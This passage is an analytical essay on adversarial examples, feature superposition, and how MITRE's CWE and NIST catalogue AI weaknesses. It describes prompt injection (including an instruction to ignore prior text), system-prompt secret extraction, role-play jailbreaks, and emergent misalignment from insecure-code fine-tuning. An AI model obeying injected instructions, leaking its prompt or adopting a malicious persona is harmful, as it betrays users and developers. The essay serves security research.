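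But emergent misalignment also has a plausible explanation that doesn't involve overlap. Wang and colleagues focus on persona features, which represent kinds of character that a model can adopt. A malicious character would write deliberately insecure code, so a model trained on such code might learn the character too. *BLOCK-EM* gives further evidence that particular features matter. Preventing a small, fixed set of features from growing stronger during fine-tuning reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95 percent, without making the model worse at the task it was learning. This result would be expected whether the features spread the misalignment through overlap or simply represented it. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would have to remove the overlap during fine-tuning but keep the features, as Madl did with output vectors.

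## Other causes of adversarial examples, and tracing a failure to its cause

Researchers have proposed several explanations for adversarial examples, and most don't involve overlapping features. Superposition could be a weakness even if it caused only a small share of failures, but security engineers would then need a way to tell which failures it caused.

### Small effects that add up

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argue that neural networks are easy to attack because they behave too much like linear functions. Suppose a classifier's score for "cat" is a weighted sum of the 150,528 numbers in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, and every weight is 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker changes each number by 1/255 of the brightness range, which is too little to see, and chooses the sign that raises the score. The score rises by 5.9, whereas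 random signs would typically change it by about 0.015. The arithmetic is the same as in the example of 400 overlapping features, but here the small contributions come from pixels, so no two features have to overlap.

This argument led them to the fast gradient sign method, the single-step attack that Gorton and Lewis later used on ResNet-18. One network misclassified 89.4 percent of the inputs the attack produced, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent. Goodfellow and colleagues take the success of an attack that needs so little computation as evidence for their explanation.

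A ReLU network divides the input space into regions and is exactly linear within each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that images and their attacked versions lay in different regions, and that the network was less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The paper presents this as a refutation of the linear explanation of adversarial examples, which is probably too strong. A network can still be roughly linear along a path that crosses many boundaries if its slope changes only slightly at each one.

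Stevinson and colleagues accept that linearity makes gradient attacks possible, but argue that the arrangement of overlapping features determines which directions are sensitive. That is true of their toy classifier, where every input number counts as evidence and an attack on orthogonal features succeeds only by changing the correct answer. But people decide the correct answer for a photograph, and they may ignore evidence that the network uses. The effects of many small pixel changes can then add up to fool a network whose features are all orthogonal.

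### Patterns that people ignore

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, base their explanation on this gap between people and networks. They use "feature" for any function $f$ of the input, whether or not a network represents it as a direction. For a task with two labels, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, they compare two averages:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[y\,f(x)\right] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\right].$$

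The left-hand average measures how well the feature predicts the label on ordinary inputs, and the right-hand average measures how well it does so after the worst permitted perturbation. For a useful but non-robust feature, the left-hand average is positive and the right-hand one is negative, so the feature helps on ordinary inputs but an attacker can make it predict the wrong label.

In one experiment, they altered pictures until a classifier mistook, for example, a dog for a cat, and then labelled the altered picture "cat". A new network trained only on such pictures classified ordinary, unaltered images well. The training labels look wrong to a person, so the network must have learned something about real cats from the perturbations. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) notes that this account also explains transfer, since different networks can learn the same fragile patterns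 from the same data. But the paper questions whether these patterns are really useful beyond ordinary classifiers, in networks trained in other ways.

Gorton and Lewis reply that the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful circuits. This may be right, but a new network should learn little about cats from a perturbation that worked only through another network's accidental overlaps. In the pentagon example, the best attack from class 2 to class 1 also adds some evidence for class 1 itself. A new network could learn from that part and ignore the rest. So the experiment shows that attacks contain genuine evidence for the target class, but not how much of their strength comes from it.

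Stevinson and colleagues also dispute that fragility is a property of the feature itself. In their view, the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether its direction overlaps with the directions the network uses to distinguish between classes.

Elimadi tries to combine the two explanations. He trained the toy model on 30 strong features, with values up to 6, to represent robust features, and 70 weak ones, with values up to 0.2, to represent non-robust features. Adversarial training removed exactly the 70 weak features at every sparsity he tested, including two at which ordinary training kept all 100. The model had less superposition because it had fewer features to represent.

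However, the result follows largely from the sizes he chose. His attacks were a tenth as long as the average input, so their length was at least 0.9. An attack that long could erase or imitate about twenty of the weak features, even if every direction were orthogonal to every other. The experiment shows that removing fragile features can reduce superposition, but the features may have been fragile simply because they were small.

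### Errors that are never far away

A third explanation comes from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, where even a small set of errors can lie close to almost every correct input. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (2026) gives the standard definition of this effect, called concentration of measure. Take any set $A$ that contains at least half of the probability, and let $A_\varepsilon$ also include every point within $\varepsilon$ of it. The concentration function is the largest share of the probability that can remain outside:

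$$\alpha(\varepsilon) = \sup\{\,1 - \mu(A_\varepsilon) : \mu(A) \ge 1/2\,\}.$$

On a high-dimensional sphere this share falls exponentially as $\varepsilon$ grows.

Suppose inputs are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in 1,000 dimensions, and a classifier is wrong on one input in a thousand. The errors are farthest from the other inputs if they form a single round cap. Even then, a typical input is only about 0.1 away from an error. If the classifier were wrong on one input in a million, the distance would rise to 0.15. With the original error rate in 100,000 dimensions, the distance would be 0.01.

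*Adversarial Spheres* (2018), by Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, tested this idea with networks that had to tell points on one sphere from points on a larger sphere around it. Several trained networks classified most random points correctly, yet these points were close to misclassified ones. The explanation applies to any classifier with a small error rate, whatever its internal representations.

It is less clear that concentration of measure applies to photographs, which don't fill the space of possible images evenly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, says that concentration of measure probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) gives an example on a 100-dimensional sphere in which a classifier is quite robust when each class's inputs cluster in a small region.

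That clustering creates a different problem. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, point out that if the data occupy a low-dimensional surface, an attacker can move an input off it in many directions. A network may classify points on the surface well but points just off it badly, because training rarely includes those.

Superposition fits this account rather well. Stevinson and colleagues expect interference attacks to leave the surface, because these attacks activate features in combinations that don't occur in natural data. Geometry would then explain why unfamiliar inputs are always nearby, and superposition would be one reason the network handles them badly. Stevinson and colleagues also object that earlier accounts, including this one, make few quantitative predictions about which perturbations will work.

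### Low-rank weights

A weight matrix has low rank if its outputs fill only a few dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes vulnerability to such matrices because they can stretch some directions far more than others, which gives small changes along the stretched directions a large effect. A low-rank classification layer also forces class directions to overlap, so the low-rank and superposition explanations often lead to the same predictions.

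Stevinson and colleagues separate them with two small models. Both place class 1 along one axis of a plane and class 2 along the other. Model A puts class 3 halfway between them, at $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, while model B puts it at $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$. The best attack from class 1 to class 2 leaves the evidence for class 3 unchanged in model A, but in model B it changes the evidence for class 3 more than for any other class.

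The two models have the same rank and stretch their inputs by the same factors, $\sqrt{2}$ and 1, but they aren't equally easy to attack. If an input contains evidence of 1 for class 1 and none for the others, an attacker needs a perturbation of length 0.71 to make class 2's score equal class 1's in model A, but only 0.50 in model B. So the perturbation needed depends on the particular overlaps as well as the rank, at least in linear models this small.

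### Six phenomena with two explanations each

Gorton and Lewis think that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples, because it can explain all six of the related phenomena they know of. The table compares the superposition explanation for each with one that doesn't require features to overlap. For transfer, the table uses Stevinson and colleagues' account.

| Phenomenon | Explanation from superposition | Explanation without overlap |
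|---|---|---|
| Nearly all networks have adversarial examples | An attacker can change a feature through those that overlap with it, layer after layer | Small pixel effects add up, and errors lie close to most inputs |
| Perturbations look like noise | They change many features unrelated to the target | They contain predictive patterns that people don't recognise |
| Attacks transfer between networks | Similar data produce similar overlaps | Networks learn the same fragile patterns |
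| Adversarial training is difficult and lowers ordinary accuracy | Less superposition means less capacity | The network has to give up useful but fragile patterns |
| Adversarially trained networks are easier to interpret | Neurons can each represent one feature, with less noise | The remaining patterns are ones people also use |
| Training on mislabelled, attacked images works on ordinary ones | The attacks combine useful circuits that interfere | The attacks contain real evidence for the new label |

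The facts in the table are compatible with superposition but don't favour it over its rivals, since every row has a plausible explanation on both sides. The last row is somewhat easier to explain with fragile patterns, because that explanation directly predicts what the new network will learn. Most of the explanations could also be true together. Experiments that change one cause while holding the others fixed are much better evidence, but so far researchers have done this for superposition only in small or specially built networks.

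### Whether superposition is necessary

Superposition can be enough to make a network vulnerable to adversarial examples, but it is not necessary. An attacker will use whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that this weakness may be superposition in networks with too little capacity and something else in others. In their bottleneck experiments, vision transformers with a dimension for every class were still easy to attack, which fits this view.

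In principle, a network can also be easy to attack when its features have orthogonal directions. Suppose a network adds hours on a 12-hour clock and represents hour $a$ by two orthogonal features, the cosine and sine of $30a$ degrees. To add two hours, it adds their angles and outputs the nearest hour. Neighbouring hours are 30 degrees apart, so the answer changes once an attacker rotates either angle by more than 15 degrees. If the network receives each hour as a list of 12 numbers, with a 1 for the given hour and zeros elsewhere, a perturbation of length 0.11 is enough to change the answer, and no number in the list has to change by more than 0.05. On a clock with 113 hours, a perturbation of length 0.004 is enough.

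A network that combined several such clocks running at different speeds would be harder to attack, because two hours close together on one clock can be far apart on another.

Whether such a network is free of superposition depends on what counts as a feature. If the features are the cosine and sine, they don't interfere with each other. But if each of the 12 hours is a feature, the simple clock represents 12 features in two dimensions. Neighbouring hours overlap by 0.87, and a decoder can still recover every hour, so this meets the usual definition of superposition. A clearer counterexample is a feature so weak that an attacker can erase it within the budget, because its fragility doesn't depend on any other feature.

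Many attacks on language models also seem to work without interference. An attacker may prompt a chatbot to play a character who ignores its rules, or hide instructions in a web page that the model will read. These attacks succeed because the model reads the meaning of the text correctly. The apparently meaningless strings that attackers find by gradient search are more plausible cases of interference.

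Researchers don't know how much superposition contributes to adversarial vulnerability in ordinary deep networks. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they can't measure its contribution because they have no way to change superposition directly in a real model. Their evidence from ResNet-18 relies on how well SAEs reconstruct its activations, and Shi and colleagues caution that nobody has ruled out other influences on that measure. Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training can increase the estimated number of features, which appears to conflict with the ResNet-18 evidence. In September 2026, Shi and colleagues concluded that controlled examples link overlapping directions to vulnerability, but that it is still unclear whether this mechanism is necessary or common in deep networks generally.

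### What would trace one failure to interference

An engineer can trace a crash to one out-of-bounds write by adding the missing size check and running the same input again. When a network misclassifies an image, there is no such faulty step to correct, because every step in its calculation was permitted.

In toy models, researchers can trace an attack because they know the features. Gorton and Lewis drew each feature as a point, joined overlapping features with lines, and highlighted the ones involved in a given input. In ordinarily trained models, clean inputs activated a few features that interfered little with each other, while attacked inputs activated many features that did interfere.

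In real networks, the nearest equivalent is to count active SAE entries. Gorton and Lewis argue that if attacks exploit interference, they should activate more features, since an attacker can use each one to disturb others. The average count nearly tripled under PGD in the last stage of ResNet-18, which fits this prediction, but it rose only from 62 to 76 and from 73 to 101 in the two stages before that.

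The rise in active features is suggestive, but it doesn't show what caused a failure. An attack that added fragile but genuine evidence for the wrong class would also activate more features. Any unfamiliar activation vector might do the same, and Gorton and Lewis give no count for random noise of the same size. The count isn't a reliable sign of an attack, since the single-step attack barely changed it in the last stage. The counts are also averages over many images, so they don't identify which features caused any particular error.

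SAEs at least retain the information that makes an attack work. Stevinson and colleagues took an image model from the CLIP family and replaced the activations in one layer with an SAE's reconstruction of them. Attacks that succeeded on the original model still succeeded on 98 or 99 percent of images in three of the layers they tested, and on 89 percent in the last. An investigator could therefore reasonably look for the cause of an error among the SAE's entries. Stevinson and colleagues compared active entries on clean, attacked and randomly noisy images, but describe this work as preliminary.

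To attribute an error to interference, an investigator would have to separate the change in a feature's readout into a real change in that feature and interference from other features. They could then subtract only the interference and run the rest of the network. If this restored the correct answer and subtracting a random vector of the same size did not, interference would be the likely cause.

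But the activation vector doesn't determine this division. In the pentagon, features 2 and 5 at strength 1 produce the same vector as feature 1 at strength 0.62, and only the input shows which description is right. An SAE's training favours explanations with few active entries, so it would tend to report feature 1 even when the input contains features 2 and 5. It could therefore present an interference attack as an ordinary detection of the target feature. SAE readouts can also shift independently of the model. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) found that changing one token in a prompt altered many active SAE entries but left the language model's own activations largely unchanged.

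An investigator can avoid this ambiguity by changing the network instead of interpreting its activations. Wilkinson and Anley come close to tracing a failure this way. Their digit classifier passes the same drawing through one branch with overlap and another without it, and only the branch with overlap classifies it as a 5. Madl does something similar in a language model by removing one output vector's overlap with its neighbours. Doing this for an ordinary misclassification would usually mean editing a middle layer, where researchers have only estimates of the feature directions. Moving one direction also changes its overlap with all the others, so the edit could remove the error under investigation but create new ones.

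## How weakness catalogues classify attacks on AI models

Security catalogues mostly classify failures of AI models by what the attacker did or which safeguard was missing, and rarely by a cause inside the model. An interference attack would therefore already fit into several of them, but it would be grouped with attacks that have nothing to do with overlapping features.

Some of this is deliberate, because the lists cover different things. MITRE's *Twenty Years of Community-Developed Cybersecurity Weakness Knowledge* describes CAPEC, a catalogue of attack patterns, as covering what an adversary does. An entry for superposition would belong in CWE, which covers the underlying conditions that make attacks possible.

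### Catalogues of attacks

Two widely used references on AI security name their entries after attacks. AI 100-2, from the US standards institute NIST, is a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, and MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of techniques that attackers use against AI systems. Gurple's *Prompt Injection*, a cross-reference between such lists, gives the example of an attacker who slips instructions into the text that a language model reads. This attack is called "Prompt Injection" (NISTAML.018) in the 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy and "LLM Prompt Injection" (AML.T0051) in ATLAS. OWASP, a software security non-profit, also uses the attack's name for LLM01, the first entry in its top ten for language-model applications.

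The same cross-reference links this one attack to six different CWE entries, including command injection, code injection and improper escaping of output. An attack can succeed because of any of several weaknesses, so an engineer can't tell from the attack alone what to fix. The same is true of adversarial examples. PGD could produce both a perturbation that exploits overlapping features and one that erases a single weak feature, and there would be no reason to separate them in a catalogue of attacks.

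### The AI entries in CWE

In April 2026, MITRE added a view to CWE that collects 17 weaknesses relevant to AI products. According to MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, 13 of them are general software flaws that often occur in these products, such as cross-site scripting and missing authorization. The other four are specific to AI.

| Entry | Level | Added | What the product does wrong |
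|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-1039, adversarial perturbations | Class | March 2018 | It does not properly detect or handle inputs made to fool a recognition system |
| CWE-1426, generative AI output | Base | July 2024 | It does not sufficiently check a model's output against its policies |
| CWE-1427, prompt injection | Base | November 2024 | It builds prompts in which the model cannot tell user input from the developer's instructions |
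| CWE-1434, inference parameters | Base | September 2025 | It runs a model with settings that produce too many errors |

The first two entries describe missing safeguards. CWE-1427 gives a cause, but that cause is how the product builds its prompts, not the model's representations. CWE-1434 concerns configuration, such as the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Its definition refers to an "unacceptably high" rate of errors, so CWE already has an AI entry that depends on degree.

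Interference attacks on classifiers would currently go under CWE-1039. MITRE's guidelines warn against defining a weakness by the absence of a protection, and this entry comes close to doing so. A missing size check is also a missing protection, but the buffer's size determines exactly what the program should have checked. No comparable calculation shows which inputs a classifier should have rejected.

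MITRE's *CWE-1039* is also very broad, with examples ranging from altered road signs to "jailbreak" prompts, which get round a chatbot's safety rules. MITRE equates jailbreaking with prompt injection in this entry, although its guidance for CWE-1427 suggests that jailbreaking may have a different root cause.

MITRE comes closest to naming an internal cause when it calls the weakness "the result of choices made during optimization". Elsewhere in the entry, it blames inadequate training data and inadequate testing. Inadequate data doesn't explain the overlapping features in the toy models, because the researchers could generate as much synthetic data as they liked. The features overlapped because the networks had too few dimensions, and more data of the same kind would not have changed that.

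An incomplete account of the cause can lead to poor advice. The entry's first suggested mitigation is to prune or compress the model to keep only the weights most relevant to the task. If interference is the cause, compression could make the model more vulnerable. For example, if an engineer cut ResNet-18's final layer from 512 dimensions to 256 and still required it to distinguish 1,000 classes, the attacker's gain from overlap would rise from 1.4 to about 2.0, assuming evenly spread directions. If fragile features are the cause, pruning that removed them might make the model less vulnerable, so an engineer would need to know which cause applied.

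MITRE acknowledges the gap. It asks anyone filing a vulnerability under CWE-1039 to look for the original mistake first, and notes that the entry has no base-level weaknesses beneath it. In its notes on the AI view, MITRE adds that common attacks on AI are still difficult to tell from the weaknesses that allow them. MITRE's related catalogue, D3FEND, links defences to weaknesses through the digital objects involved, but its *CWE-1039* page has no such objects defined yet.

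Few vulnerabilities have been filed under the entry, and cve.yack.one's *CWE-1039* lists three CVE records. One that fits well is OffSeq's *CVE-2025-26644*, which describes a flaw in Windows Hello, Microsoft's biometric login, that lets a local attacker spoof the system with perturbed input. Another, in GCVE's *CWE-1039*, concerns several Cisco products in which a remote attacker could bypass the Snort detection engine. Snort mainly compares network traffic with human-written rules, so this record probably does not involve a neural network.

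### A warning about every classifier

The closest precedent for treating a property of neural networks as a vulnerability is VU#425163, a note published in March 2020 by the response centre CERT/CC. The centre's notes typically cover flaws in particular products, but this one covered neural networks trained by gradient descent to classify inputs, whoever made them. VU#425163 called the problem "a vulnerability in the algorithm".

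They also defined it formally. Training looks for parameters $\theta$ that minimise the expected error, and in practice settles for a good approximation, $\hat{\theta}$. If it finds them by stochastic gradient descent, the authors claim, an attacker can take the network $f(\hat{\theta}, \cdot)$ and find an input $x'$ such that

$$\lVert x - x' \rVert < \varepsilon, \qquad f(\hat{\theta}, x) = y, \qquad f(\hat{\theta}, x') = y',$$

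where $\varepsilon$ is arbitrary and $y'$ is an arbitrarily different label.

This definition is unclear about which inputs $x$ it covers. If it covers every input and every $\varepsilon$, the claim is false. In the pentagon classifier, an attacker needed a perturbation of length at least 0.37 to move one input to the boundary between two classes. If it requires only that some input has a differently labelled neighbour within $\varepsilon$, the claim holds for any classifier that divides a continuous space into two or more classes, since points on either side of a boundary can be arbitrarily close. The definition also doesn't require the second label to be wrong.

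Gradient descent is a doubtful cause as well. Stevinson and colleagues' toy classifier was trained by gradient descent, yet it resisted every attack once its layer was wide enough. Since developers train nearly all neural networks this way, naming gradient descent as the cause doesn't help them much. Similarly, it would be reasonable to warn that all programs written in C are vulnerable, but programmers couldn't tell from that warning which line to change.

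The note was well founded as a warning. Its examples included speech recognition that transcribed whatever the attacker chose, glasses frames that defeated facial recognition, and stickers on a closed course that made a Tesla change lanes. Its estimates of the effort required ranged from seconds to weeks of ordinary computing time.

CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution. It recommended two general measures:

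1. Developers should train and test their models on adversarial examples. The note calls this the only well-tested defence, but says that it makes attacks harder without guaranteeing that they fail.
2. They should surround the model with other protections, as they would with any software, so that a single wrong classification does less damage.

In its note, CERT/CC rejected defences that process the input first or only hide the model's gradients, because these fail against an attacker who knows about them. MITRE's mitigations for CWE-1039, last updated in April 2025, still include input transformations and defensive distillation, a training method that mainly makes gradients less useful to an attacker. The entry gives no effectiveness ratings and doesn't cite the CERT/CC note.

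Little seems to have followed directly from the note. CERT/CC notified no vendors because the note described no particular product. It left the severity fields blank, so the score is zero, and last revised the note in June 2020. Jonathan Spring, who co-wrote the note, later co-wrote an article for CISA arguing that AI should be secure by design like other software, and MITRE cites that article in its AI view. But the note had no owner who could release a patch, and no test for whether a later model was free of the flaw.

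An advisory on superposition would have the same problem if it covered every network with more features than dimensions. ResNet-18 and Llama 3 8B would both qualify because of their output layers alone, and their developers would not learn which overlaps an attacker could use.

### How prompt injection got its own entry

Prompt injection became a recognised weakness much faster. A researcher at the security firm Praetorian submitted the entry, CWE-1427, in June 2024, and MITRE published it that November after its AI working group commented on the draft. CIRCL lists 29 vulnerabilities that reference CWE-1427, the latest from November 2026. CWE-1039 is more than six years older, but about a tenth as many vulnerabilities reference it. The two counts come from different databases, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

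These records describe vulnerabilities in identifiable products. In GitLab, for instance, an attacker could use prompt injection to copy the contents of a private issue, and GCVE's *CWE-1427* lists the exact versions affected. MITRE's examples include a library that used a language model to write database queries, which an attacker could exploit to run arbitrary Python code.

CWE-1427 arises when a product puts the developer's instructions and someone else's text into one prompt, and the model may follow instructions in either. As in a stack overflow, user data sits beside what controls the program. MITRE therefore places CWE-1427 under command injection, a weakness security engineers already knew. It places CWE-1039 under two of its most abstract entries and says it isn't sure they are the right ones.

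MITRE's *CWE-1427* illustrates the flaw with an application that takes two CWE identifiers from a user and asks a chatbot to explain the difference between the entries. An attacker enters "CWE-78" followed by an instruction to ignore everything before it and write a poem about parrots, and the chatbot writes the poem. The fix is to accept only "CWE-" followed by digits, so that the program rejects the attack before it reaches the model.

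Most prompts can't have such a narrow format. In MITRE's second example, an agent that tells jokes has a secret token in its system prompt and reveals it when a user asks. The repaired version adds an instruction to refuse such requests, which MITRE says reduces the risk significantly. MITRE also says that confirming the behaviour is gone requires thorough testing and continuous monitoring, and that it is better to keep secrets out of the prompt.

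MITRE rates the effectiveness of "proper sanitization" of user input as high. That is plausible for the first example but hard to believe for a chatbot that has to accept ordinary English, since a malicious instruction may contain no unusual characters. MITRE also says that a model often can't distinguish malicious from legitimate language. If so, developers can limit what a successful injection achieves, but they can't rule one out while the model reads untrusted text.

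A weakness can enter the catalogue without a complete fix or an explanation of what happens inside the network. Someone reviewing a product can see that it puts a web page and the developer's instructions into the same prompt, even if nobody knows why the model followed instructions in the web page. Superposition is harder to see. A reviewer can compare the number of classes with the number of dimensions at the output layer, but nearly every large model has more classes than dimensions there, and in the middle layers the number of features is unknown.

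### Whether a design choice can be a weakness

One objection to any entry for superposition is that superposition doesn't result from a mistake, such as a programmer forgetting a size check. Training rewards a network for sharing dimensions between features, and this sharing usually reduces the network's errors.

CWE doesn't require a mistake in that sense. MITRE explains in its notes on the AI view that it describes most weaknesses by potentially insecure behaviour, whether that behaviour comes from the design, code, configuration or data. There are two good precedents in hardware, both of which began as ways to improve computers.

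The first is *Rowhammer*. Computer memory stores each bit as an electric charge, and manufacturers pack the cells closely together to fit more of them on a chip. Each time the processor opens a row of cells, it slightly disturbs the charge in the neighbouring rows. The chip refreshes all the charges several times a second, so ordinary programs are rarely affected. But an attacker who opens the same rows many thousands of times between two refreshes can flip a bit in a neighbouring row, even if their program isn't allowed to write there. In 2015, researchers used such bit flips to gain control of an operating system.

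Rowhammer is a closer analogy to superposition than the buffer overflow is. Every memory access by the attacker's program is legitimate, just as every step in a network's calculation is permitted. The harm comes from many small disturbances that add up past a threshold, which ordinary use seldom reaches. The remedy is to space the memory cells farther apart, but this reduces how much data each chip can hold.

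The closest entry in CWE appears to be CWE-1256, one of 35 entries that MITRE's *Differences between Version 4.0 and Version 4.1* lists as new. Its original title, "Hardware Features Enable Physical Attacks from Software", does not refer to densely packed cells and would also cover other ways software can misuse physical effects.

The second precedent is *transient execution*. A fast processor predicts which way a program will branch, runs ahead, and discards the results if the prediction was wrong. But data it loaded while running ahead can remain in the cache, a small store of recently used memory, and an attacker can work out what was loaded by timing later accesses. In some processors, different programs also share the predictor's memory of past branches, so an attacker can use one program to train the predictor to make a mistake the attacker can exploit in another. Researchers disclosed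 the best-known of these attacks, Spectre and Meltdown, in January 2018.

MITRE lists the shared predictor as CWE-1423, "Exposure of Sensitive Information caused by Shared Microarchitectural Predictor State that Influences Transient Execution". The wording is useful for superposition because it names both an internal cause and a harmful result. The weakness is that sharing exposes secrets, not prediction or sharing by itself. MITRE treats overlapping memory regions similarly. Its *CWE-119* entry lists "Improper Handling of Overlap Between Protected Memory Ranges" among the possible earlier causes of a memory error, so the flaw is in how a product handles the overlap.

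These precedents largely answer the objection about design, but they don't supply a rule for neural networks. Before anyone discovered the attacks, people already expected that memory would return whatever a program last wrote there and that one program wouldn't learn another's secrets, so it was clear that something had gone wrong. No developer has promised that a network's readout for "floppy ear" will be independent of its readout for "wheel", and in many networks nobody could locate either readout.

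### A draft entry for superposition

A CWE entry for superposition would have to describe a failure to control interference between features, because a network with more features than dimensions may still be safe in use. MITRE has no such entry, and the wording of the draft below is only illustrative. The draft follows CWE's fields, including some that MITRE introduced with version 5.0.

| CWE field | Draft content | Can it be filled? |
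|---|---|---|
| Name | Insufficient Isolation of Features in a Neural Network Representation | Yes |
| Description | The product bases a security decision on a network's readout of a feature, but does not keep interference from other features below the level that changes the decision | Only where someone has identified the features and set the limit |
| Abstraction | Base | Doubtful, because a base entry needs specific methods of detection and prevention |
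| Dimensions | Behaviour: reads one feature as another. Resource: activation space. Technology: neural networks | Yes |
| Modes of introduction | Design, when developers choose a layer's width; training, when the network arranges its features | Yes |
| Common consequences | Integrity: an attacker bypasses a protection that relies on the readout | In toy models and small experiments |
| Detection methods | Measure overlaps between feature directions; search for inputs that exploit them | Well in toy models, poorly elsewhere |
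| Potential mitigations | Give critical features directions orthogonal to the rest | In small or edited networks, with no general effectiveness rating |
| Observed examples | CVE records traced to interference | No |

The description works well for the pentagon, where the decoder's bias sets the limit. One active neighbour of feature 1 stays within that limit, but two exceed it. Anyone who knows the five directions can check this with arithmetic.

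For an ordinary image classifier, the same check would require a list of the network's features, a limit for each one, and a decision about which inputs the network has to withstand. A buffer's size doesn't depend on the tool used to measure it, but SAEs only estimate the list of features, and their estimates vary between training runs. The same model could therefore pass the check with one list and fail it with another.

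The last row of the table shows the most serious gap. CWE grew out of real vulnerabilities, but the evidence for superposition consists of controlled experiments, a hand-drawn digit, and some language models that acquired a preference for a token left out of their training. This evidence supports a mechanism, but none of it is a reported product failure. The Windows Hello flaw might involve interference, but attributing it to perturbed input, as its record does, does not establish the internal cause.

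Even a complete entry for interference would need a place in the CWE hierarchy. CWE-1039, the obvious parent, covers failure to handle perturbed inputs and has no base-level entries beneath it. Interference doesn't fit there because a child in CWE is a more specific kind of its parent, and interference is one possible cause of that failure. CWE can also record that one weakness can precede another, as an arithmetic error can precede an overflow. Using that relationship here would mean revising CWE-1039, because MITRE currently says that weakness "does not depend on other weaknesses".

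Neither category contains the other. An attacker can fool a classifier by erasing a weak feature whose direction overlaps with no other, and the overlap in Madl's experiments had its effect through training, without anyone perturbing an input. Version 5.0 added an "Overlaps" relationship for the uncommon case in which two entries partly share a scope, which would accurately describe these two.

MITRE suggests that CWE-1039 might belong beside incorrect type conversion (CWE-704), as a case of recognising an input as the wrong type. Interference fits that description well, since a later layer receives a signal produced by some features and treats it as evidence of another. A program can guard against type errors by labelling each value with its type and checking the label before using the value, but this repair does not carry over to interference because an activation vector contains no record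 of which features produced it.

For now, superposition belongs in CWE-1039 as a possible cause. MITRE could add it to the modes of introduction, next to inadequate data and testing. Version 5.0 allows that field to refer to phases of AI development, such as training. MITRE could also add a research-gap note about the lack of detection methods. These small changes would warn developers that compressing a model might increase the overlap between its features.

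A separate entry would be reasonable once someone traced a failure in a deployed product to particular overlaps between features and showed that removing them, while changing little else, stopped the attack. Cisco explains that the CWE working group on AI accepts outside proposals and first decides whether each one is in scope. A proposal with one such case would be much easier to judge than one based on toy models, though MITRE would still want to see the same cause in other products.

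## How memory safety is guaranteed, and what an equivalent guarantee for features would be

Security engineers can respond to a type of error by making it harder to exploit (mitigation) or by making it impossible (removal). They spent decades mostly mitigating memory errors, and attackers kept finding ways around the mitigations. Removal has worked much better, partly because people could state exactly what a memory-safe program must not do. Nobody has an equally good statement for features in a neural network.

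### Defences that leave the error in place

A *stack canary* is a value the compiler places between a function's local variables and its return address. An overflow that writes straight through memory, like Aleph One's, has to overwrite the canary before it reaches the return address. The program checks the canary just before the function returns and stops if the value has changed. *Do we still need canaries in the coal mine?* (2024) cites a survey that found canaries in 85 percent of desktop programs.

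A canary doesn't help if the attacker can write to a chosen address and skip over it, or if the variable they want to overwrite lies before it. *Protecting the stack with PACed canaries* (Nyman, 2019) points out that attackers can also read the canary through a separate flaw or guess it by brute force. If a server restarts after each crash with the same eight-byte canary, an attacker who overwrites one byte at a time needs at most 8 × 256 = 2,048 guesses.

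Non-executable memory stops the processor from running instructions stored on the stack or heap, which defeats the attack Aleph One described. Attackers responded by using code already in the program. They can point the return address at an existing library function, or chain together short fragments of code that each end in a return instruction. According to *SoK*, a 2013 survey by Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, no policy can stop the attack at this stage, because a program has to be able to run its own code.

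Address randomization moves the program's parts to different locations on each run, so the attacker doesn't know where to point the return address. A single leaked address can undo this, and an out-of-bounds read may leak one. As of 2023, Linux distributions enabled both randomization and non-executable memory by default (*Memory Simulations, Security and Optimization in a Verified Compiler*, 2023).

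By 2013, attackers could defeat all the protections then in use, according to Szekeres and colleagues. *It Is Time to Standardize Principles and Practices for Software Memory Safety* says that mitigations tend to fail in the long run because some block only a narrow range of attacks and others rely on secrets that an attacker can learn or guess. Despite these defences and a lot of manual auditing, the rate of memory-safety vulnerabilities stayed roughly constant for more than two decades. Hiding a neural network's gradients, a defence that CERT/CC rejected, has the same flaw as address randomization, since it withholds information from the attacker but leaves every adversarial example in place.

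### Ruling out the error

A language with bounds checks stores each buffer's length and compares every index with it before an access. Given Aleph One's 255 As, a program in such a language would stop before writing the seventeenth. The programmer's mistake would still be there, and an attacker could still use it to crash the program, but not to control what it did next.

Bounds checks don't prevent a program from using memory it has already released, since the access may lie within the old bounds. The programming language Rust prevents this with *ownership*. Each value has one owner, and the program releases the value's memory when the owner goes out of scope. Other code can borrow a reference to the value, but the compiler rejects the program unless it can establish that no reference outlives the value. The compiler also allows either one reference that can change the value or any number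 that can only read it at a time. The compiler makes these checks before the program runs, so they don't slow it down, although Rust still checks most array indices at run time.

CHERI puts the protection in the processor, so it also works for C. It replaces each pointer with a *capability*, which contains an address, the bounds of the memory it may access, and its permissions. The processor checks the bounds at every access. A program can narrow a capability's bounds but can't widen them. If ordinary data overwrites a capability, the processor clears a hidden tag, and the program can no longer use the result as a pointer. Unlike a canary, this protection doesn't rely on a secret that an attacker could guess.

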